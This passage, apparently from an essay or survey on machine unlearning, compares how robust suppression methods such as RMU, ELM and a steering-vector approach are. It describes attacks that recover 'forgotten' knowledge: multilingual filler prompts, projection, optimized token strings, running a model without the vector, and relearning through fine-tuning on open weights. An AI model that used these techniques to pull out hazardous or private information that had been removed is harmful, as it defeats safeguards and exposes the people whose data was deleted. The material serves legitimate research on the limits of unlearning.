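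Unlearned models vary in the same way. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* tested eight methods with simple prompt attacks. Adding Hindi filler text to the questions brought ELM's accuracy back to 57.3%, whereas RMU held up well. Yet projection completely reversed RMU on Zephyr-7B. RMU would therefore seem robust if tested only with simple prompts, but testing it only with projection would overestimate what an ordinary user could get out of it.

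The two kinds of access aren't entirely separate. An attacker who has the weights can use them to optimize a string of tokens and then publish it, and anyone could type that string into a chat window that runs the same model. This is harder when the developer has never released the weights.

### Suppression behind an interface and in open weights

It can be reasonable to accept suppression if users can reach a model only through text. They can't alter activations, and the developer can filter outputs, watch for attacks and replace the model when someone finds a leak. Suppression can also take little compute and be easy to undo if it blocks too much. *Nullify* (2026) uses no training. For each question in the forget set, it records the model's activations with a prompt that leads to the memorized answer and with one that leads to "I don't know". It averages the difference and adds the resulting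 vector while the model runs, which pushes the model towards declining. The weights still hold everything they held before, but a chat user can't switch the vector off.

This case depends on tests with the kinds of input that users will try, including other languages, paraphrases and long conversations. It is also weaker if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal the weights. It may not satisfy a person who has asked a company to delete their data, since the data would still be in the model even if no user could extract it.

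The case mostly fails for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model protected by a method like Nullify can run it without the vector. If the suppression is in the weights, they can try steering, projection or fine-tuning for as long as they like, and the developer can't recall the copies. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider how quickly unlearned models regain "forgotten" knowledge in further training a serious security concern, especially for open-weight models.

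An attacker can reteach a model anything that is available elsewhere, so removing published biology mainly makes it harder to get back. But if training has removed a private address that appears nowhere else, nobody can restore it without already knowing it. A vector built from the unlearned model alone might still reveal the address if training only suppressed it, even to someone who had no other way to find it.
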